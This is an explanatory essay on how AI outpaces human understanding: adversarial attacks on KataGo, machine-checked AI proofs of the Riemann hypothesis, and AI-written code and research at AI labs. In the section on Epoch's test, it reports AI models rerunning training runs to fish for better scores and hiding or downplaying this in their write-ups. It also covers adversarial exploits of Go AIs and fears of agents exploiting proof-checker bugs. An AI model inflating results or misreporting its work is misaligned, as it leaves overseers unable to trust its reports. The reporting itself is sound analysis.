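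The attacker is otherwise a terrible Go player and loses to amateurs. Based on their games, Elo's formula would rate it about 600 points above KataGo, which beats professionals, who beat those amateurs. A single rating scale can't represent this circle. A strong amateur can also learn the attacker's trick and use it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

Retraining KataGo has made the attack harder but has not eliminated it. KataGo's developer added examples of the ring to its training, after which the original attacker no longer won. For *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) retrained the attacker, and it won 65% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. When KataGo searched 65,536 positions, the attacker won 27%, according to *Beyond the Board*, from the research organization FAR.AI. The developer then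 trained KataGo on the new attacks too, but another attacker beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of attack and defense, in which each program trained against the latest version of the other. The last attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move. A separately trained attacker won 81% at 512 positions, but *Iterated adversarial training* reports only 4% at 4,096, so the defense did help somewhat. Using a different type of neural network from KataGo's did not remove the weakness either. Beginners, by contrast, can easily learn to defend a ring.

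A program discovered the attack after a great many practice games against KataGo, so its success should not be credited to human insight. But it does show that a machine can be far better than people on average and still make blunders that a person watching would prevent.

### Why the games are a special case

People still play both games in large numbers, and they play better than they used to. But the result of a chess tournament matters only because players and spectators care about it, and they want to see people compete. Organizers can therefore ban engines without losing anything the public values. An employer who buys translations usually wants the translation itself and has no similar reason to exclude AI.

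Correspondence chess shows what can happen without a ban on engines. Players have kept their titles and some of their enthusiasm, and entries to qualifying-norm tournaments rose 6% in 2024. Yet Tani could not find 17 qualified players willing to contest the latest world final, which started with 15. Edwards expects accountants, doctors and lawyers to come under similar strain within a decade. The analogy is imperfect because the best result a chess player can get against perfect play is a draw, while most work can keep getting better or cheaper.

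Chess and Go are also unusually well suited to learning from a machine. Their rules are fixed, the winner is known as soon as a game ends, and a player can check any move with an engine in seconds. Professionals improved at Go under these conditions, which much other work doesn't provide. A manager who makes a bad hire, for example, may not find out for a year and may never know how the other candidate would have done.

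The method used in chess to test whether people still contribute also works in other fields. It compares the machine's results with and without a person. Both sides need the same hardware and the same amount of time, or the comparison will credit the person with the effect of a second computer. In 2014 the side with a person was around 40 Elo points stronger, before any correction for differences in hardware and time. A hospital can make the same comparison for diagnoses by counting errors. KataGo's weakness against rings of stones is a reason to repeat the test under deliberately difficult conditions, since a person who adds nothing in a thousand ordinary games might still save one in which an opponent exploits such a weakness.

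## Mathematics in 2026: proofs that are correct but not yet understood

The clearest case so far of a comprehension gap came in 2026, when AI produced proofs of major theorems that computers could check from beginning to end but nobody could explain. Proofs should be easier to learn from than AlphaZero's moves, because a complete proof gives a reason for every step, while grandmasters who study the moves have to guess at the ideas behind them.

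Early in 2026, it was still unclear how much research mathematics AI could do. The First Proof project collects problems that mathematicians have solved but never posted online. In its second round, experts graded answers to ten such problems from four AI systems using models available in late May. According to the mathematician Terence Tao in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), seven of the ten problems received at least one answer that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

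In September, OpenAI released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up" and give infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In October, it posted 722 mathematics papers by an AI model. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that few people noticed, because Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude, on the same day.

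Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It states that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some that mathematicians already understood. This gives the tightest possible limit on the error in the standard estimate of how many primes there are up to a given number. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is wrong by at most about 1.1 million. Mathematicians can find the actual error, about 38,000, by counting the primes, but they need the hypothesis to limit the error for numbers too large to count up to.

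According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), Alpöge published a four-page note and no paper. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Williams thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Alpöge had a version in ordinary language but considered it too long and unreadable to post. Three days after the announcement, Alpöge admitted that the page count in it, which many news reports had repeated, was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

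*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line." Earlier, Alpöge had suggested which direction to take. Nobody knows whether Claude would have found the proof without that guidance, because there was no comparison run without it.

### What a computer check guarantees

A formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that people could in theory do this by hand, but the number of steps makes a computer necessary. In Lean, the author writes a statement and its proof. If the computer accepts the proof, the statement follows from the axioms. But the computer cannot tell whether the statement means what its author intended, so people still have to check that.

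In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a two-line Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is wrong. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample to Buzzard's version. Lean accepts that version as well formed, though it would reject any proof of it.

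A mistake that made the theorem too easy would be more dangerous. If the code had covered only values of *n* that are multiples of four, a case Fermat could prove, Lean would have accepted a short, valid proof of the wrong theorem. Machine-checked software carries the same risk because a program can be proved to meet a specification that leaves out something important.

Buzzard could spot the mistake because the statement was only two lines long, but some statements are far longer. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

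OpenAI's October papers show why people need to check what the Lean code proves. About 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but in around 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed it did. OpenAI later withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error.

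The checking software can also contain mistakes. Lean relies on a small program called the kernel, which has to approve every proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that people using AI found several bugs in Lean's kernel and in other proof checkers in 2026. Some mathematicians worried that an AI agent would exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent do so without being asked, but began building a new checker, con-leche, partly in response. Con-leche comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that the usual axioms of set theory are consistent.

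### Certified in a day

The Riemann proof was much easier to certify than its length suggests, because Lean's main library, Mathlib, already contained a statement of the hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described that statement more than a year before the proof. Experts had therefore agreed on how to state the theorem before anyone knew what the proof would look like, and Alpöge and Claude could not adjust the statement to fit their proof.

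The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared on November 21, the day after the release. It goes through four questions that Buzzard had published nine days earlier:

1. *Is the statement right?* It was Mathlib's own, which specialists in Lean and number theory had reviewed.
2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people had compiled it without errors and obtained the same file.
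3. *Does the code prove that statement?* Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's and found them identical.
4. *Is the proof valid?* Lean's official kernel accepted it, as did con-leche and several checkers by other programmers in different languages.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate check and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel then checked nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems and found no errors.

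Claude was also involved in some of the checking. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), it wrote con-leche under Breitner's close supervision. Rubinstein ran the Waterloo check with Anthropic's coding tool. The result does not depend on Claude's word, however, because the official kernel and the second kernel in Rubinstein's check are not Claude's work, and anyone with a large enough computer can run them again. For the proof to be wrong, several programs by different people would have to contain compatible errors.

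Three days after the certification, Buzzard told The Register, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted by McBurnett). By then there was little doubt that it was true. Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that experts usually need months to check a proof of this importance. A referee who checks a proof by reading every step generally learns how the argument works. Lean lets mathematicians trust a proof without reading it, so they can now be certain of a theorem without learning anything from its proof.

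A proof can take millions of lines of code without creating a comprehension gap. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that earlier in 2026, Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard, the man in the title, said the result taught mathematicians nothing about mathematics. Number theorists had understood a proof of the theorem since the 1990s, so the new code only confirmed what they already knew.

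### Why a backlog forms

Tao divides the work of solving a problem into five stages:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Generation | Someone finds a proof |
| Verification | Someone establishes that it is correct |
| Exposition | Someone explains it so that other mathematicians can follow |
| Acceptance | Other mathematicians digest it, value it and use it in their own work |
| Absorption | The result enters textbooks and standard theory, often with a better proof |

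When proofs were scarce, the first stage was the difficult one, and the others could usually keep pace. Mathematicians could roughly measure progress by counting solved problems, because solving one normally also produced new techniques, trained students and improved people's understanding of the subject. AI has greatly sped up generation and, with Lean, verification. Exposition has improved less, and the last two stages still depend on the time of a limited number of experts.

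Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the mathematicians in a field prove and verify ten theorems a month and can explain and absorb ten. If AI raises proof and verification to 100 a month while explanation and absorption stay at ten, 1,080 verified theorems will be waiting after a year. Clearing them would take nine years even if no more arrived. Faster verification wouldn't help, because it would only add theorems to the queue sooner.

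Signs of this appeared before the Riemann proof. In August, Tao reported that a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős already held dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many were probably correct, but for a substantial number, no expert had volunteered to vouch for them. Some of the people who submitted them said they weren't qualified to judge.

AI may also help with the third stage. First Proof's referees graded exposition as well as correctness, and the seven passes suggest that some AI proofs are already readable enough. Tao expects AI's writing to improve but sees a danger in too much polish. Human authors tend to leave traces of difficulty, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that help readers see where to slow down. A polished AI text can make the hard step look as routine as the others.

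Acceptance is harder to speed up, because other people must first understand a result and start to use it. Tao considers this absorption the slowest and most valuable stage. It also matters for AI, because the models learned mathematics from theories that people had already understood and organized.

Most proposed remedies would direct more human effort to the later stages. Tao suggests that journals shouldn't publish a result unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and would treat a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete even if a computer has verified it. By that rule, the Riemann proof was incomplete when it was certified. In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026) wants mathematicians to get as much credit for an original explanation of why a theorem is true as they have traditionally got for proving a new one.

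Another response is to convert all existing mathematics into Lean. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), seven specialists in formal proof warn against rushing this. They argue that a well-coordinated effort could greatly expand discovery, but that a careless one would probably do lasting damage. In Tao's terms, a careless effort would put still more resources into verification, which no longer causes the delay.

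### How AI proofs differ from human ones

Mathematicians often complain that AI proofs are long-winded and hard to follow. Two studies have tried to measure how they differ from human proofs.

*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compares how proofs use intermediate claims in 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects and in Mathlib. Suppose a claim takes ten steps to prove and the main argument needs it four times. Repeating the proof each time takes 40 steps. Proving it once and referring back to it takes about 15, including the steps needed to state and cite it. If the argument needs the claim only once, stating it separately only adds two steps.

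Aryal calculated how much each proof could be shortened by making the best use of its intermediate claims, and how much of that reduction it achieved. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the possible reduction, and Mathlib's achieved 73%. The intermediate claims made the proof longer overall in 40% of OpenAI's proofs and 13% of Mathlib's.

Mathlib is a demanding standard. Its volunteers review and shorten proofs before accepting them, and they write theorems for other people to reuse. Part of the difference also comes from automated tactics, commands that make Lean work out a routine step by itself and can add a lot of bulk. In proofs without them, the figures were 55% and 86%. Aryal also looked at two human research projects that nobody had polished like this. Their proofs were about as long as OpenAI's and left as many assumptions unused, but contained about half as many intermediate claims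 for their length. Some of the features that seem typical of AI may therefore be typical of first drafts.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, asked three AI models to prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* in order. For each proof, a model could use only Euclid's definitions, his axioms and the earlier propositions. The researchers compared which of these the AI and Euclid had cited by dividing the number of items cited in both proofs by the number cited in either. If one proof cites A, B and C and the other cites B, C and D, they share two of four items and score 0.5.

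Three runs of Claude Opus 4.6 had an average similarity of 0.68 with one another and 0.37 with Euclid. About 40% of Claude's citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% for Euclid, who relied more on propositions already proved.

The gap between 0.68 and 0.37 probably exaggerates the difference between AI and people. Runs of a single model are likely to resemble each other, and Euclid is only one author, so the study doesn't show how much two human mathematicians would differ. In 68% of the Opus proofs, the argument followed the same path as Euclid's and differed only in how much detail it cited. Another 27% took a different route. Among newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 took a different route for 34 propositions and GPT-6 Astra for 161.

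Both studies measured only the proofs, not how well readers understood them. A proof from first principles might even be easier for a beginner, who doesn't yet know the later theorems. To find out whether AI proofs are harder to understand, researchers would have to give mathematicians AI and human proofs of the same theorem and test what they learned.

### Whether a proof has to be understood

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, who study the philosophy of mathematics and science, think the celebrations were misplaced. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that proofs must be intelligible and shareable to do their job. Mathematicians value a proof because, in principle, each of them can go through it alone and see that it works, so they don't have to accept the theorem on someone else's word.

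Anyone with a large computer can repeat the Lean check alone, but would learn only that the software had accepted the proof. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians routinely trust results outside their own specialties, and that human proofs often contain gaps and small errors. But when a number theorist relies on a theorem from geometry, there are geometers who understand it, whereas no group of mathematicians understood the Riemann proof after it was certified.

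Understanding a proof also helps mathematicians apply its argument elsewhere. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, describe how experienced readers judge a proof by its "smell" before checking the details. A good proof shows which parts contain the key ideas and which are routine. Readers can then guess whether the method would work on a related problem, or how to repair it if one step turned out to be wrong, but a list of 17 million correct lines doesn't give them this guidance.

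But even an unintelligible proof can settle other results. Mathematicians have proved many theorems on the condition that the Riemann hypothesis or its generalized version is true, and those theorems now hold without that condition. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, with a guarantee that depended on the generalized hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude proved that version too, at least for the family of functions that Miller's test needs, so the guarantee now holds whether or not anyone can explain why. "Empty" is therefore too strong, although De Toffoli and Duede are right that the proof had not yet given mathematicians most of what they want from one.

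The more hopeful view is that understanding will come later, as it did for Go players who studied programs' unexplained moves. Yates compares the proof to AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol. Mathematicians are in some ways better placed than those players, because the proof contains every step of the reasoning, while a Go program gives only a move and an estimate of who is winning.

On November 25, five days after the original release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a much shorter version of the code, which they had written with Claude. It proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length, and it passed Rubinstein's checks the next day. Alpöge had already said on X that most of the original code probably wasn't needed.

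A proof's length only partly indicates how clear it is. The same team also released a "readable" edition of about 300,000 lines, four times as long as the compact one. Someone who wants to learn the argument may well be better off with the longer version.

### How far experts have got

Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the argument for the original Riemann hypothesis, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The guide is meant to present the proof in the style of classical number theory. The first draft, dated November 21, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265.

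The guide shows that the hypothesis follows from two estimates and one main inequality, which limits the size of a weighted sum over powers of primes. It proves the two estimates from published theorems and reduces the main inequality to 13 hypotheses in familiar mathematical terms. It proves none of the 13 outright, but works through the simplest case in full.

The Lean proof is complete without the guide, so these 13 gaps don't cast doubt on the theorem. At each gap, the human explanation still has to refer readers to the code. A number theorist can now see the outline of the argument but can't yet follow all of it without Lean.

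Other mathematicians are working on it too. On December 1, eleven days after the release, Jack Thorne gave a talk on the proof in Cambridge to an audience of hundreds, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Most of OpenAI's 722 papers won't attract this much expert attention, so understanding them may take much longer.

The gap also depends partly on how companies choose to publish. Earlier in the year, Claude had found a lesser result about the zeta function while trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic says Claude wrote it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then studied the work to understand what was new and how it related to earlier research, while another employee worked with Claude on a Lean proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic released the code first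 and left the explanation for later.

### When someone has to act on a result

Ten days after the Riemann proof, which hardly anyone had to act on, Anthropic published results with more immediate consequences. An internal Claude model had written four papers on lattice cryptography, which is meant to protect data from quantum computers. As The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), one paper described a new attack and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems. Lean had checked the proofs.

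A lattice is a regular grid of points, and lattice-based cryptography relies on problems that are very hard to solve in hundreds of dimensions. The new attack is a quantum algorithm that runs in quasi-polynomial time on some lattices with extra structure. For a problem of size 1,000, a typical exponential method might take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, a quasi-polynomial one about 2¹⁰⁰ and a fast polynomial one about 2³⁰. These figures don't estimate the real attack, but they show why the result was alarming and why it didn't automatically break anything.

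Governments and companies needed to know whether the attack worked against ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the American standards for exchanging secret keys and signing data. Lean could be used to confirm that the theorem about the algorithm was correct, but people who understood both the theorem and the systems in use had to judge whether those systems were close enough to the ones in the theorem to be at risk.

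On the day of publication, a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack did not break either standard. However, the panel expected the attack to improve and advised organizations to continue moving to cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. Three days later, on December 3, the US standards agency, NIST, announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

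So experts could reach a useful judgment within hours, even about new AI-generated mathematics. They had papers to read as well as code, and their question was narrower than why a theorem is true. The forecast that the attack will improve depends more on their understanding of it than the rest of their judgment does. If AI's results in this field became too hard for cryptographers to follow, they could still confirm that an attack worked but would have less warning of the next one.

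### Measuring the delay

The comprehension gap in mathematics can be measured as the time between the verification of a result and the first adequate explanation by a person who did not produce the result. For Fermat's Last Theorem, this delay is negative, at about -30 years, because mathematicians could explain a proof long before a computer verified one. For the Riemann hypothesis, the delay began on November 21. Rubinstein's second draft does not end it, because the draft's central inequality still rests on 13 unproved hypotheses.

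Tao's rule for authors provides a good definition of "adequate". The person should be able to give a clear, expert-level talk on the result and answer questions about it without an AI system's help, even if they used one while learning the proof. Otherwise the test could credit them with understanding that only the AI can supply.

The share of verified results that remain unexplained after, say, six months would be a better measure than the average delay before a result is explained. The average would leave out every theorem that nobody had explained yet, so it could look healthy while the backlog grew if experts kept picking the easiest proofs. Researchers should sample at random from a large collection such as OpenAI's, because a problem as famous as the Riemann hypothesis will attract volunteers even if other results go unexplained.

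## Software and research inside AI companies

Lean specialists could certify the Riemann proof in a day because they had already agreed on exactly what it had to prove. Most software has no exact statement of what it must do, so people check it by reading it. In code review, a colleague reads a programmer's change, looks for mistakes, and approves it before it becomes part of the shared code. This works only if the reviewer can keep up with the author. At the leading AI companies, AI systems now usually write the code, including some of the code for training and testing their successors.

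### What people still do

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Both can be true because a programmer who asks for a feature, rejects the first version and accepts the second has steered the change without writing any of the code.

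The 88% is a rare public measure of human involvement at a leading company, but it doesn't distinguish directing an agent from checking its work. Someone who tells an agent what to build may never read the result. The figure also doesn't show what would have happened without the person, whose input might have prevented a serious fault or made no difference.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labor. In September the company announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set research priorities, chose which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to deploy a system.

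The share of work that AI agents complete without human intervention is growing quickly. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI estimates that it rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. People still stepped in on most tasks in both groups.

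### Whether reviewers can keep up

In the second quarter of 2026, contributors at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, according to company figures analyzed by Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR. A programmer who used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' code would now need eight hours at the same reading speed, and so would have to skim, skip some of it or give part of the reviewing to AI. Some people produce far more than the average. Udinmwen reports that top researchers at OpenAI run up computing bills of as much as $23,000 a day with coding agents, and one person probably could not read everything the agents produce for that money.

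Data from ordinary software companies suggest that code review is already under strain. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a survey of research on programming with AI, cites records of 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams collected by Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering work. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than the productivity gains. Bugs per developer would rise even at constant quality if everyone wrote more code. Incidents per change account for that, so their rise is more worrying. The records can't show that AI caused these increases, and AI companies may review their code more carefully than the average firm.

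### People misjudge their own gain

Programmers might accept more bugs in return for a large enough gain in speed, but they are poor judges of how large the gain is. The best-known evidence, now mainly of historical interest, is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on the large public software projects they worked on. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one, with equal odds. When AI was allowed, most used a code editor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

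The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively.

Those models are long out of date, and the result applied only to experts working on code they knew well. A month after publishing it, METR (2025) said it had considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers".

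METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more (METR, 2026). The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out a small slowdown, but METR believes both probably understate the real gain.

The study ran into trouble because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation too. Among participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Others ran several agents at once, which made it unclear how many hours to count toward each task.

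Suppose, for example, that a developer has two tasks, and AI cuts the first from 10 hours to 9 and the second from 20 hours to 2. If the developer submits only the first because the second would be miserable without AI, the trial will show a saving of 10%, when the true saving across both tasks is 63%.

As trials have run into difficulty, researchers have relied more on surveys, which bring back the original problem. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their gains from AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. When METR asked how much more *valuable* their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. For example, a researcher can use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the dashboard has little value.

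METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR suspects this is because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

### From more code to faster progress

Even an accurate count of code wouldn't show how much faster research is going. Kwa offers a simple way to think about it. Suppose researchers used to spend a share *β* of their time on code, and AI multiplies their code output by *M* while the rest of their work stays the same. In a standard economic model, their total output grows by

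*U* = *M*^*β*

If *β* = 0.5, eight times as much code (*M* = 8) makes each researcher only about 2.8 times as productive (*U*), because the other half of the job hasn't sped up. AI code may also be wordier. By a very rough estimate, developers in METR's first trial wrote 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for the extra lines reduces *M* to about 4.4 and *U* to about 2.1.

Research also needs computing power for experiments, which better programmers don't provide. Kwa uses an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the pace of progress scales with researchers' output to the power of 0.55. On that estimate, a 2.8-fold increase in output speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.8. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and Kwa notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

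For METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

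According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. That is close to Kwa's 1.8, but this may be a coincidence, because other reasonable analyses of the test scores put the total acceleration anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models reduces it to 1.4.

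Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

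Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. Decrypt reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The Argon model scored above that trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

The following month, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict this. In an interview published on November 29, he described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) adds that Kavukcuoglu credited it with a faster release schedule but did not claim that the process runs by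 itself.

Both accounts could be true. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between October 13 and November 18, each with a different balance of speed and depth, but a company can release more versions without its best model improving any faster. Each further improvement may also be getting harder to make, in which case AI could be doing much of the work while progress continues at its old pace. For now, the October finding deserves more weight because Google tied it to a measured trend, while the reports of the interview include no comparable figure.

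### Inventing something new

Research requires ideas worth testing, as well as writing code and running experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's attempt to test the whole process. The researchers picked a recent human invention, a training method in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes, and chose two AI models that had never seen the paper describing it. Each model got 3,000 hours of specialized chip time, had no internet access, and was told to invent a training method better than a strong existing one.

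The score was the share of the human method's improvement over the existing one that the AI's method achieved. For example, if the existing method scored 50 and the human method 70, an AI method that scored 53 would have achieved 15% of the improvement. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15%, or 35% on a more generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and Sol seems to have got its improvement by copying earlier methods that it had access to. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve on the existing one.

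Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. When they got stuck, the models reran nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If a worthless method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. The transcripts show the models knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out.

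Epoch's staff could still catch this, but only by checking every result themselves, which uses up some of the time that AI saves. A reviewer who read only the write-ups might well have believed them.

Newer models did better, but GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human paper in training. Even with that advantage, neither fully matched its result. They evidently had trouble both thinking of a good idea and carrying it out. However, Epoch tested only one invention, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

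In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but this study and Epoch's test together suggest that in mid-2026 experienced people were still adding a good deal to AI research, mostly by judging which results to believe.

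### Where the next reviewers come from

People usually acquire that kind of judgment by doing the work themselves for years. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what happens when beginners have AI do the work. They asked 52 programmers, most early in their careers, to complete two short tasks with a software library none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on the library without AI.

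The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67%. AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The widest gap was on questions about debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned.

Scores varied with how people used the assistant. Those who had it do the whole task typically scored below 40%, while those who asked it for explanations, or asked only about concepts, typically scored 65% or more. The programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have done well anyway.

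These programmers failed to pick up an ability rather than losing one they had, so this isn't quite deskilling. The effect could take years to appear in a company, because its current reviewers learned to program before AI could do it for them and will keep catching mistakes for as long as they stay. Successors who have mostly delegated to AI may approve code they couldn't have debugged.

One short session with one library is weak evidence for a forecast like that. Programmers may also no longer need to know a library by heart, just as few now need to know how a processor handles each instruction. But Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested reading code and finding faults in it, the skills a reviewer needs.

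### Proofs in place of reading

Perhaps people won't need to read so much code, because a program can come with a proof that it has some desirable property, and a computer can check the proof. This used to take far too much expert work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that in some cases Claude first had to patch bugs it had found. When code has such a proof, a reviewer can read a short statement of what the computer has checked instead of thousands of lines of code. This is the strongest reason to think that checking can keep up with AI's output.

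The proofs cover less than "verified" might suggest. One set shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors cannot crash with a memory error, but only for programs that do one thing at a time and inputs up to a fixed size. If that size were 1,000 characters, the proof would not cover a fault that appeared only at 1,001. Proofs of this kind also don't rule out mistakes unrelated to memory, such as a payroll program paying everyone twice.

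Reviewers therefore still have to decide whether the property is the one that matters, as mathematicians do with a statement in Lean. This is easiest for problems such as memory errors, which nobody wants in any program, and much harder for a company's own software, where the requirements may be only half written down. No proof of this kind would have helped Epoch's researchers, because the models' code ran correctly and the problem was in the models' claims about the results.

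### Why this case could widen the others

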